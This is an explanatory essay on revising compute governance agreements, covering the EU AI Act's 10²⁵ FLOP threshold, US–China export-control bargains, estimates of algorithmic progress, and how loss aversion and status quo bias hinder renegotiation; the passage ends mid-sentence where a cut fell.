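# Status Quo Baselines and the Revision of Compute Governance Agreements

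## What counts as a compute governance agreement, and who can change one?

Compute governance is the attempt to steer artificial intelligence through rules on the processing power it needs. Governments already restrict exports of advanced chips and attach legal duties to very large training runs, and researchers have drafted treaties that would go further. Most of these rules depend on numerical thresholds that become outdated as chips and training methods improve.

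The European Union faces such a case. Its AI Act, the bloc's general law on artificial intelligence, presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses "systemic" risk, and puts extra duties on its developer. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) reported that the figure dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission, the EU's executive, to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. An internal note had already listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi saw a tension between keeping up with the market and keeping the law predictable for the companies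 it covers.

This figure is fairly easy to change because the Commission can propose and adopt a new one. If two rival governments had negotiated it, either could refuse to change it or ask for something in return.

### Compute, thresholds and licences

Compute means the processing power used to train or run AI systems, or the chips that supply it. The usual unit for an amount of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic. Engineers measure chip speed in FLOP per second. The law review article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares an amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP per second the car's speed.

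The Machine Intelligence Research Institute calculates in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that sixteen H100s, data-centre chips made by the American company Nvidia, would need 730 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. That is roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each chip, close to its full rated speed, which real training runs do not reach. At the same speed, reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would take sixteen chips twenty years, or 16,000 chips about a week.

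Compute appeals to regulators because it is physical. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) points out that large training runs are detectable because they often need thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power, and that governments can withhold chips in a way that they cannot withhold algorithms or data. Officials can also count compute, and a handful of firms dominate key steps in making the chips. The paper also recommends that governments periodically revisit the list of controlled technologies.

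A compute threshold is a stated amount of training compute or chip performance above which a legal duty, a licence requirement or a ban applies. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using a training threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and pairing it with a mechanism for updating the number. A threshold's effect also depends on what counts as training compute, and there is no agreed standard for that. Most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. The AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. A regulator could therefore tighten or loosen a limit by changing what is counted, even if the number stays the same.

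An export control is a law that forbids companies to send listed goods, software or know-how to certain countries or recipients without the government's permission, called a licence. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), a company that wants to ship dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses) to one of sixteen American organisations applies to China's commerce ministry, which grants licences to applicants that meet its requirements.

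American chip controls work in a similar way. A performance score determines which chips need a licence, but officials have a good deal of discretion because they decide which applications to approve. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. A change in licensing policy can therefore move the practical limit without any change to the score in the regulation.

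### Four kinds of arrangement

A domestic rule binds people and companies in one jurisdiction, and that jurisdiction can change it without foreign consent. The first compute threshold to take effect anywhere was a domestic rule that President Biden set by executive order in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order on returning to office. California's legislature passed a bill with a compute threshold in 2024, and the governor vetoed it.

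The AI Act belongs here too, although 27 countries share it, because the EU's institutions make and amend it as a single legislature. Article 51 (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, can also rewrite the Act. They did so in May 2026 to deal with problems such as missing technical standards, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

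Allied governments can coordinate their export controls while each keeps its own law. The main standing example is the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which more than forty states maintain a common list of arms and dual-use goods, including computers. They change the list by consensus, so any one state can block a change. Each government then writes the list into national law and may control more than it requires, so a state that blocks a change cannot stop the others from adopting stricter controls on their own.

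Smaller groups of governments also make agreements. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, describes a pact under which the United States and eight other governments will identify and protect AI technologies and supply chains that are vulnerable to China. This pact is looser than a shared performance limit.

Rivals can also strike a reciprocal bargain, in which each side holds back one of its own measures in exchange for the other's restraint. The current example is the US–China truce, a time-limited mutual suspension of trade and export measures that began in November 2025. It affects AI through the supply of chips and materials, but sets no ceiling on training compute. The US has suspended its affiliates rule, which would extend export restrictions from listed companies to their affiliates, and China has suspended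 a general ban on exports to the US of gallium and germanium, metals that chipmakers use.

A treaty limiting training would be the most demanding arrangement, and it exists only as a proposal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely, has drafted one that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would have to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, obtain approval in advance and accept monitoring. People could keep using existing models, including those trained above the limit. The institute estimates that a run at the limit costs about a million dollars, so the ban would reach far below the frontier. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions 10²⁵ FLOP as a possible initial ceiling for a worldwide mechanism to pause training.

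As of December 2026, no binding international limit on training compute is in force. The EU's threshold comes closest. A developer who crosses it takes on duties but may still train the model.

Talks between Washington and Beijing have produced other things. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for handling AI incidents, though Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify. In November the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump also spoke of "minimum guardrails" but said the leaders had not gone into a definition.

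A numerical limit seems unlikely soon. When an AI executive proposed slowing frontier development in September, Trump rejected the idea, arguing that America must stay ahead of China. The executive conceded that a verifiable US–China limit might not be achievable, according to Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*.

| Arrangement | Example and status | Number | Who must consent to a change | If nobody agrees |
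|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic rule | EU AI Act, in force | 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute | The Commission, provided that neither Parliament nor Council objects | The old number stays |
| Coordinated export controls | Wassenaar Arrangement, in operation | Performance limits for computers in a common list | Every participating state | The old list stays, and each state may add controls of its own |
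| Reciprocal bargain | US–China truce, in operation | No compute figure; affiliates rule suspended until 10 January 2027 | Each government for its own measures, and both for the exchange to continue | The suspended measures return |
| Training treaty | Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft, proposed | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | States would first have to join; the draft then allows updates | No international ceiling |

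The last column matters as much as the one beside it because deadlock has different effects under different agreements. If EU institutions or Wassenaar members deadlock, the existing number stays in force, however old it is, but if Washington and Beijing deadlock, the suspensions expire and older restrictions return. A party that likes the present arrangement can therefore keep it under the AI Act by doing nothing, while under the truce it has to get the suspensions extended.

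### Baseline, reference point and reversion point

People often use "the status quo" to mean three different things. The baseline is the state of affairs that an agreement specifies, or its negotiators use, for measuring a proposed change. The reference point is the level against which a party judges an outcome to be a gain or a loss. The reversion point is what applies if the parties fail to agree on anything new.

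Suppose one country lets a rival buy chips with a performance score of up to 100 under a one-year agreement. If the two do not renew it, an older law applies again and the limit drops to 60. The rival's planners have designed their data centres around chips that score 200, because the seller's officials had hinted that the limit would rise that high. The seller now offers 150.

The offer is 150, which is 50 more than the baseline of 100. The buyer's reference point is 200, so the same offer feels like a loss of 50. The reversion point is 60, so the buyer would give up 90 by walking away. All three comparisons are correct. A seller who looks only at the baseline will expect thanks and may be puzzled by the buyer's anger. If the buyer looks only at the reference point, they may turn down a deal that is much better than walking away.

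The affiliates rule shows how far the levels can diverge in practice. The US Commerce Department published it on 30 September 2025 and suspended it on 10 November, and companies have now worked without it for more than a year. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), the suspension ends in January unless the department extends it again, so the rule's return is the reversion point. An American official could describe that return as the end of a temporary favour, but a Chinese company used to buying without the extra licences would more likely experience it as a new restriction.

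### How a one-sided rule comes to work as a bargain

On paper, the affiliates rule is a domestic rule that the United States alone controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, extended the rule's suspension in November 2026 by a final rule under a 2018 US statute, without prior notice or public comment. The published notice contains no promise by China.

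China has still given something in return for the American suspension of the affiliates rule. The two presidents agreed in September to extend the truce by two months, as Wu reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). On 9 November, the day the American extension took effect, China announced that it would suspend its own measures for two more months. Ma (2026), in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, lists additional tariffs, special port fees, export controls on sixteen American entities and sanctions on eleven more companies. Xinhua reported that the commerce ministry described its decision on the sixteen entities as carrying out the consensus of the latest round of trade talks. Washington can legally reinstate the affiliates rule at any time, but doing so would put the Chinese suspensions at risk, and that risk provides some of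 the restraint that a treaty obligation would.

Even when neither side made a concession to get a rule, the rule can change their later bargaining positions, because the other side adapts to it. Bessent said in November that Chinese orders for the H200 were few because China was trying to build its own range of chips, and guessed that it was many years behind. He was defending the administration's policy, and weak orders might also reflect pressure from Beijing on its own firms. But if his explanation is even partly right, permission to buy the H200 is worth less to China than it was before that investment began. The United States would then be in a different bargaining position than when it wrote the rule, and lifting the control would not bring back the old trade.

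Companies that adapt to an arrangement can also end up with something to lose. Chinese companies have rented computing power in data centres outside China, and in mid-November the Commerce Department moved to restrict that access. Although no agreement had promised them this access, companies that had built their work around rented chips faced a loss, and their government gained another issue to raise in the next negotiation.

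Such a bargain is weaker than a treaty in that no common text defines what would break it. The United States tightened its chip controls on 16 November, during the truce. Eight days later China extended the suspension of its metals ban, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), but kept a separate ban on dual-use exports to American military users. Beijing may consider chip limits outside the exchange, or it may have judged that retaliation would do China too much harm. The extension is consistent with both explanations, but they would lead to different forecasts of how China will respond to the next tightening.

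## Why do compute thresholds go out of date, and which way should they move?

A compute threshold stands in for something regulators cannot measure as easily, such as what a model can do or how close its developer is to the frontier. The number in the law stays fixed while both change. Since 2023 the EU's figure of 10²⁵ FLOP has become outdated in two opposite ways. Leading developers now train with far more compute than that, and other developers need far less to match the leaders' 2023 models.

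### What makes a number age

Growth in the largest training runs is the easiest change to measure. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of fourfold to sixfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses about the same rate and states that the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

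This growth has been uneven. If OpenAI had kept to its earlier pattern, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Epoch AI expects that this growth could slow after 2027 if developers stop lengthening their runs.

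Thresholds also go out of date as computing hardware gets cheaper and data centres grow. Epoch AI's dashboard shows that AI chip performance per dollar has risen by 49 per cent a year since 2023, so the same money buys about 3.3 times as much compute after three years. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest site could complete more than twenty GPT-4-sized training runs a month. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the EU threshold.

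Cheaper chips let more organisations afford to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, but they do not make that model more capable. Heim and Koessler (2024) draw this distinction in *Training Compute Thresholds* and criticise the AI Act for listing "increased hardware efficiency" alongside better algorithms as a reason to amend the threshold.

Better algorithms and training data let developers train more capable models with the same amount of compute. Researchers usually express this as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability. If that amount fell by a factor of three each year, a developer could match a model that took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year later.

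### How fast is algorithmic progress?

The most quoted figure is threefold a year, from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues that used data from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pre-training. Later estimates are mostly higher, and they come from three methods.

The most direct method is to pick a level of capability, find each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fit a line through those models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this for narrow bands of capability that contain at least three such models. Its central estimate with this method is that the compute required falls tenfold a year, with individual results ranging from twofold to 400-fold.

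The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which drafted the proposed training treaty. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applies the same method to models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. Its median estimate across capability levels is sixteenfold a year. Its weighted average is sixtyfold, but the weights are subjective, and the author's forecast for the following year was about twentyfold.

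Fitting trend lines to so few models can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the compute. If that rate held for a year, compute efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

Other researchers fit a statistical model to the whole dataset, in which capability depends on compute and time. The 2024 study relied mainly on this method, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses it to estimate a rate of sixfold a year. Its weakness is that such models typically treat all laboratories as having equally good algorithms at any one time.

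A third route works backwards from results. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) starts from the length of task that a model can complete half the time. It estimates how strongly this time horizon responds to compute when algorithms stay the same, and attributes the growth that compute cannot explain to algorithms:

g_A = g_Y / ε − g_C

Here g_Y is the growth rate of the time horizon, g_C is the growth rate of training compute, and ε is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when compute rises by one per cent. The remainder, g_A, is 1.265 a year in logarithmic terms, or about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly twofold to 37-fold.

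Ho reviewed this literature in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) and gave a best guess that efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of twofold to fiftyfold. Ho found this guess hard to reconcile with how models have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so a tenfold rate implies a millionfold gain in efficiency between two designs that are not very different. Ho thinks better data explains much of the gap.

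Algorithmic progress may also have no single rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares LSTMs, an older type of neural network, with transformers, the design behind current language models. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶, so its advantage grew with the size of the run. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the paper's figures for 10²³ are extrapolations. If the pattern holds at larger scales, small runs have gained less than large ones, and a regulator who lowered a threshold at the rate measured for large runs would lower it too far.

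Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, makes the measured rates even faster. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities using 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. Analysts usually count only the compute used to train the small model, even though someone has to train the teacher first. Distillation therefore does little to advance the frontier, but it can quickly bring frontier capabilities to models below a threshold.

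Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer before it responds. A training threshold does not count this inference compute. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that governments may need to monitor inference as well if it can make models dangerously capable. Barnett adds that this extra inference might be feasible only on large clusters, which governments would already be monitoring under a treaty like MIRI's.

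### Updating in two directions

If legislators set a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP and want it to cover the same capabilities three years later, they have to lower it. Under the 2024 estimate, they would divide it by three for each year, which gives about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Under Ho's tenfold rate, the new limit would be 10²² FLOP, which a single A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, could perform in about a year at its full rated speed.

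If the legislators want to cover only models near the frontier, they have to raise the limit. At fivefold growth a year, the limit becomes 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 125,000 times what it would be if they used Ho's rate to hold capability constant.

| What the limit should track | Yearly change | 10²⁵ FLOP after three years |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed capability | Compute needed falls 3× (2024 study) | 3.7 × 10²³ |
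| A fixed capability | Compute needed falls 10× (Ho's best guess) | 10²² |
| A fixed capability | Compute needed falls 60× (MIRI's highest figure) | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| A fixed budget for chips | Performance per dollar rises 1.49× | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| A fixed distance from the frontier | Largest runs grow 5× | 1.25 × 10²⁷ |

The sixtyfold row is best read as a warning against extrapolation. An A100 could perform 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in less than two days, and it is hard to believe that anyone could match a leading 2023 model with so little compute.

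The AI Act requires updates to its compute threshold but leaves unclear whether the threshold should go up or down. Heim and Koessler point out that the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. They take this to mean that the threshold should rise as the frontier advances. But the Act also requires the Commission to consider algorithmic improvements, which are mainly a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler add two developments that the Act leaves out, either of which would justify a higher threshold. Evaluations may show that the models above the threshold are fairly harmless, and society may get better at coping with capable models.

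Most of the pressure in Europe has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported adding a way for developers to rebut the presumption of risk. Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP with periodic reviews, according to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

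Barnett reaches the opposite conclusion because the regime in *The Closing Window* has a different purpose, which is to stop anyone from training a catastrophically dangerous model. Once developers can build such a model with less compute than the limit allows, the limit has to come down. The limit cannot keep falling indefinitely, because if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train one, governments would have no large installations to watch. Barnett's plan therefore also restricts research that would make training more efficient.

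### How many models are over the line?

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and 22 more that might have. The latest models it names are from about mid-2025, so the present total is certainly higher. Many of the compute figures are rough. Where a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI infers the compute from benchmark scores, and when it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could put a model trained with half the threshold's compute over the threshold.

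Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI placed above 10²⁶ FLOP. Three months later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. From its conservative to its aggressive scenario, the projections range from 10 to 80 models for 2027 and from 61 to 528 for 2030. These totals count only new training runs, not later variants of the same model.

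In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning start instead from the total stock of AI compute and divide it among models of different sizes. They expect 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. They consider their central projections closer to a lower bound because the database they used covers only notable models.

Both studies find that the number of models above a fixed threshold grows faster and faster. Only a few developers train with the most compute, while many use a tenth or a hundredth as much. A threshold near the frontier covers only the leaders at first, but the much larger group reaches it as everyone scales up. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to handle a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

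### Is compute a good proxy for risk?

Sara Hooker, who headed the research arm of the AI company Cohere, has questioned whether any compute threshold is worth maintaining. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises her argument. Compute thresholds are based on the assumptions that more training compute means more capability and that more capability means more risk. Hooker considers both links weak. Data quality, fine-tuning and new architectures can all improve a model without a matching rise in compute, and the risk also depends on the training data, how people deploy the model and what safety work its developer did. A fixed threshold might therefore direct scrutiny at harmless large models, miss dangerous small ones and encourage developers to stay just below it.

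Cohere's examples include Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Training compute also depends on the amount of data, so a small model can use more of it than its size suggests. Comparisons between older and newer models mainly show that thresholds go out of date. They are weaker evidence that compute fails to distinguish more capable models from less capable ones in a given year. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 and several other models had already passed the EU's threshold, contrary to Cohere's complaint that existing models were unlikely to reach the thresholds.

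Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy but defend it as an initial filter. Regulators can estimate it before training starts, outsiders such as cloud providers can check it, and it exempts developers who cannot afford large runs. Models above the threshold then go through evaluations, and the results should determine which safeguards they need. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that without some filter, regulators would have to demand expensive tests of every new model, which would hurt start-ups most.

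The reply works well for a rule like the AI Act's, where a developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. If a model is included by mistake, the developer has to do some paperwork and testing. The reply is much weaker for a treaty that bans training above a compute threshold, because there the proxy alone determines what is forbidden.

Part of the argument for compute thresholds has also weakened. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added about one per cent to the total. OpenAI's emphasis on post-training for GPT-5 makes that assumption less safe. Even a good threshold will gradually miss models it was meant to cover if small models improve and nobody lowers it.

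### What this does to talks

American politicians and companies are already arguing about where to set compute thresholds. On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed safety cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOP, saying it was about a hundred times below the leading models, at roughly 10²⁷, and could burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. If the threshold is meant to track a fixed capability, its distance from the frontier doesn't matter, and 10²⁵ may already be too high.

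The same disagreement among governments could block a revision that they all say is overdue. Imagine a treaty with a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. One member wants to keep a fixed level of capability out of reach and proposes 10²². Another wants to restrain only the leaders and proposes 10²⁷. Each would rather keep the old limit than accept the other's proposal. If they split the difference in orders of magnitude, they get about 3 × 10²⁴, which is close to the old limit and suits neither purpose.

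Members who agree on which way to move the limit can still disagree widely about how far. Over three years, the two ends of Ho's interval would justify dividing the limit by 8 or by 125,000, and each government can cite the estimate that suits it.

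## How does a reference point change what counts as a concession?

Two governments can agree on which way and how far a limit should move and still reject the revision. Each would have to give up something it has now in exchange for something new. If officials on both sides care more about what they give up than what they get, they can reject a deal that would leave both countries better off.

### Gains, losses and the value function

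Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people weigh such exchanges. According to the theory, people judge an outcome by how far it lies above or below a reference point, and pay less attention to the total it leaves them with. A value function converts each gain or loss, x, into the value that a person places on it:

v(x) = x^α for a gain

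v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for a loss

Here λ is the loss-aversion coefficient. If λ is 2, a loss counts twice as much as a gain of the same size. The exponent α is usually a little below 1, so each further unit of gain or loss matters slightly less than the one before. The full theory also covers how people treat probabilities, but that part makes no difference when outcomes are certain.

In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated λ at 2.25 and α at 0.88. Researchers still use these figures, but Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* that the figures came from 25 graduate students who chose between lotteries with no real money at stake. The meta-analysis covers 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles, and the published version (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) reports a mean of 1.955, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.820 to 2.102.

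On average, people weigh losses about twice as heavily as equal gains, but the estimates vary a lot. Brown and colleagues found a median of only 1.69, which is lower than their mean because some very high estimates pull the mean up. Two earlier, narrower reviews found lower averages of 1.49 for consumers' choices between brands and 1.31 for gambles with both gains and losses.

### The same terms from two starting points

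Suppose two countries have an agreement that lets each one's companies rent computing power in the other's data centres. This access is worth 5 to each country. A proposed revision would restrict the rentals, cutting the value of access to 3, but would also commit each country to warn the other promptly of dangerous AI incidents. The warnings are worth 3. For simplicity, ignore the costs of hosting renters and sending warnings, and treat α as 1.

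Compared with the existing agreement, each country gains 3 and loses 2. If losses count the same as gains, the revision is worth 3 − 2 = 1 to each country and both accept it. If losses count double, it is worth 3 − 4 = −1 and both refuse. The decision changes when λ, the weight on losses, passes 1.5, and published averages fall on both sides of that value. Officials with a λ of 1.31 or 1.49 would accept the revision, while those with a λ of 1.69 or 1.955 would refuse it.

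If the same officials instead measure from having no agreement, the existing agreement gives them a gain of 5. The revised one gives them 3 from rentals and 3 from warnings, a gain of 6. The restriction on rentals now counts as a smaller gain instead of a loss, so λ no longer enters the sum. The officials, who had refused the revised terms, now prefer them to the existing ones.

| Reference point | What officials count | Result if losses count once | Result if losses count double |
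|---|---|---|---|
| Existing agreement | Gain of 3, loss of 2 | +1, accept | −1, refuse |
| No agreement | Gain of 6, against 5 under the old terms | Revision better by 1 | Revision better by 1 |

The change of starting point helps here because the agreement itself had given each country the access it would have to give up. A treaty that limits training instead takes away a freedom each country had before the treaty. Suppose a country loses 2 from its own restraint and gains 10 from its rival's, and a tighter limit would raise these figures to 4 and 13. The revision again brings a gain of 3 and a loss of 2. Measured from no treaty, with losses counting double, the old limit is worth 10 − 4 = 6 and the tighter one 13 − 8 = 5. Both are better than no treaty, but officials still prefer the old limit. If the treaty had expired, they would accept the tighter limit only if nobody offered to renew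 the old one.

An expiry date may not change the reference point, because companies can go on treating temporary access to chips as theirs. Their government would then see a more restricted arrangement as a loss, even though the alternative was no access.

Loss aversion can also make a fair exchange look unfair to both sides. A country that gives up something worth 2 may count the loss as 4, while the country that receives it counts a gain of 2. If both make concessions of this size, each will believe it gave twice as much as it got.

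### What people do when a contract already exists

William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named this preference for existing arrangements in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988). In one of their questionnaires, students imagined inheriting money from a great-uncle and chose among four investments: a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, Treasury bills and municipal bonds. Some students read that they had inherited cash. Others read that much of the inheritance was already in one of the four investments, and that switching would cost almost nothing in taxes and fees. Students chose an investment more often when they already held it.

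Samuelson and Zeckhauser found a similar pattern in real decisions. Long-serving Harvard employees were less likely than new ones to choose recently introduced health plans. Some may have had good reasons to keep their old plans, such as a doctor they liked, so the questionnaire is cleaner evidence. Neither study involved bargaining, though, where changing an agreement requires the other side's consent.

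In *Reference Points in Renegotiations*, Bartling and Schmidt (2012) studied bargaining in a laboratory experiment. A seller offered a buyer a price for a good to be delivered on Wednesday. The good was worth 100 to the buyer on the right day and 50 on any other, and there was a 60 per cent chance that the right day would turn out not to be Wednesday. When that happened, the seller could offer to deliver on the right day for a markup. If the buyer refused, the seller delivered on Wednesday at the original price.

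A second group of buyers and sellers bargained over the same change of day with no earlier contract. The experimenters gave them the same prices and fallback payoffs that the first group's contracts had produced, so the two groups faced identical incentives. Sellers with a contract asked for an average markup of 14.9, and sellers without one asked for 27.0. About 21 per cent of sellers with a contract switched the day for no extra money, compared with 9 per cent of sellers without one. Buyers with a contract were also more likely to reject a markup of a given size.

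The contract affected the price of the revision much more than the likelihood that buyers would accept it. Buyers accepted 92 per cent of the markups that sellers proposed under a contract and 86 per cent of those proposed without one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The change of day was worth 50 to the buyer and raised the seller's costs by at most 20, so the two sides could easily agree on it even with an old contract in place. The contract also discouraged sellers from exploiting the buyer's need for the change. An existing compute agreement could help in the same way if one government badly needs an update and the other can demand concessions in return.

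Loss aversion is one explanation for these results. Buyers may have seen any increase over the agreed price as a loss, and sellers may have expected them to. But both sides may instead have thought it unfair to raise a price after agreeing on it. Bartling and Schmidt designed the experiment to test whether a contract matters beyond its effect on the fallback, and their design does not separate the two explanations.

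Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, ran another experiment, on how people behave after they sign a contract. They had 328 students trade as buyers and sellers. Each buyer offered either a rigid contract with a fixed price or a flexible one with a price range, from which the buyer later picked the price. Sellers competed for the contracts in an auction that set the fixed price or the bottom of the range. After learning the final price, the seller delivered either normal or low quality. Low quality cost the seller an extra 5 points and the buyer 40, so a seller who cared only about money would never choose it.

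When production costs were low, sellers delivered normal quality under 94 per cent of rigid contracts and 75 per cent of flexible ones, even though the flexible contracts paid an average of 51 points against 41. Fehr and colleagues attribute this to what sellers felt entitled to. Sellers with a fixed price got what they had expected, while sellers with a price range could hope for the top of it and resent getting less.

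Rigid contracts also had a drawback, since they allowed no trade when production costs were high. Buyers still earned more from them on average, 77.9 points against 68.9 from flexible contracts, but costs were high only a fifth of the time. If costs had changed more often, buyers could have earned more from flexible contracts. Flexible contracts also worked better with a narrower price range. When the experimenters lowered the top of the range from 140 to 95, the lowest price they allowed when costs were high, the share of high-cost trades with normal quality rose from 70 to 95 per cent.

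A compute agreement that let one government choose a threshold within a range, or grant licences at its discretion, would resemble the flexible contract. The other government might resent a disappointing choice and cooperate less while staying within the rules, for example by filing reports with little detail or dragging out inspections. Negotiators who want room for adjustment could limit this resentment by making the range no wider than they expect to need.

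How terms are set also seems to matter. When a computer drew the terms at random from earlier auction results, the share of normal quality under rigid contracts fell from 94 to 84 per cent. Fehr and colleagues attribute this to the lack of competition, because they think competition makes a price seem legitimate. But Bartling and Schmidt (2015), in *Reference Points, Social Norms, and Fairness in Contract Renegotiations*, concluded that the effect of a contract did not depend on whether sellers had competed for it. The random draw also removed the sellers' part in setting the terms, which could reconcile the findings. If that is what mattered, a limit that two governments negotiated would have more authority as a reference point than an export control that one of them imposed.

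### How renegotiation can fail when both sides would gain

Herweg and Schmidt (2013) modeled this problem mathematically in *Loss Aversion and Inefficient Renegotiation*. A buyer and a seller sign a contract for a set quantity and price. Conditions then change so that another quantity would suit them better. They can renegotiate, but the old contract applies if they fail. Each compares any new offer with what the old contract would now deliver.

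Suppose that the new quantity raises the seller's costs by 1 and that losses count double for both parties. The seller wants a price increase of 2 to make up for the extra cost. The buyer counts this increase as a loss of 4, so the buyer agrees only if the new quantity is worth at least 4 more. If losses count λ times as much as gains for both parties, a change that benefits one at the other's expense has to bring a benefit of at least λ² times its cost. (In the paper, λ is only the extra weight on losses, so λ = 1 there corresponds to λ = 2 here.) If only one party is loss averse, the benefit has to be at least λ times the cost.

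Their numerical example shows how much inertia this creates. The buyer values each unit at θ, and x units cost the seller x²/2 to make, so the best quantity equals θ. The parties sign a contract for one unit when θ is 1. If losses count double, they keep that contract for any θ from 0.25 to 4. When θ is 4, trading the best quantity would create a surplus of 8, but the old contract yields only 3.5. When θ rises above 4, they renegotiate but stop short of the best quantity. At a θ of 8, they agree on two units instead of eight.

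If only one party is loss averse, the range is narrower, from 0.5 to 2. Even if both parties weight losses just 10 per cent more than gains, they ignore any change that keeps θ between about 0.83 and 1.21.

The exact widths depend on the formulas in the example, but the general pattern is that when a limit keeps going out of date, loss aversion makes the parties revise it late and by too little, without stopping them forever. If the right compute limit fell threefold a year, as the slower estimates of algorithmic progress imply, it would fall by a factor of four in about fifteen months. Loss aversion of this strength could explain a delay of about that length, but it could not explain by itself why a limit stayed the same for a decade.

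The result also rests on assumptions that may not hold:

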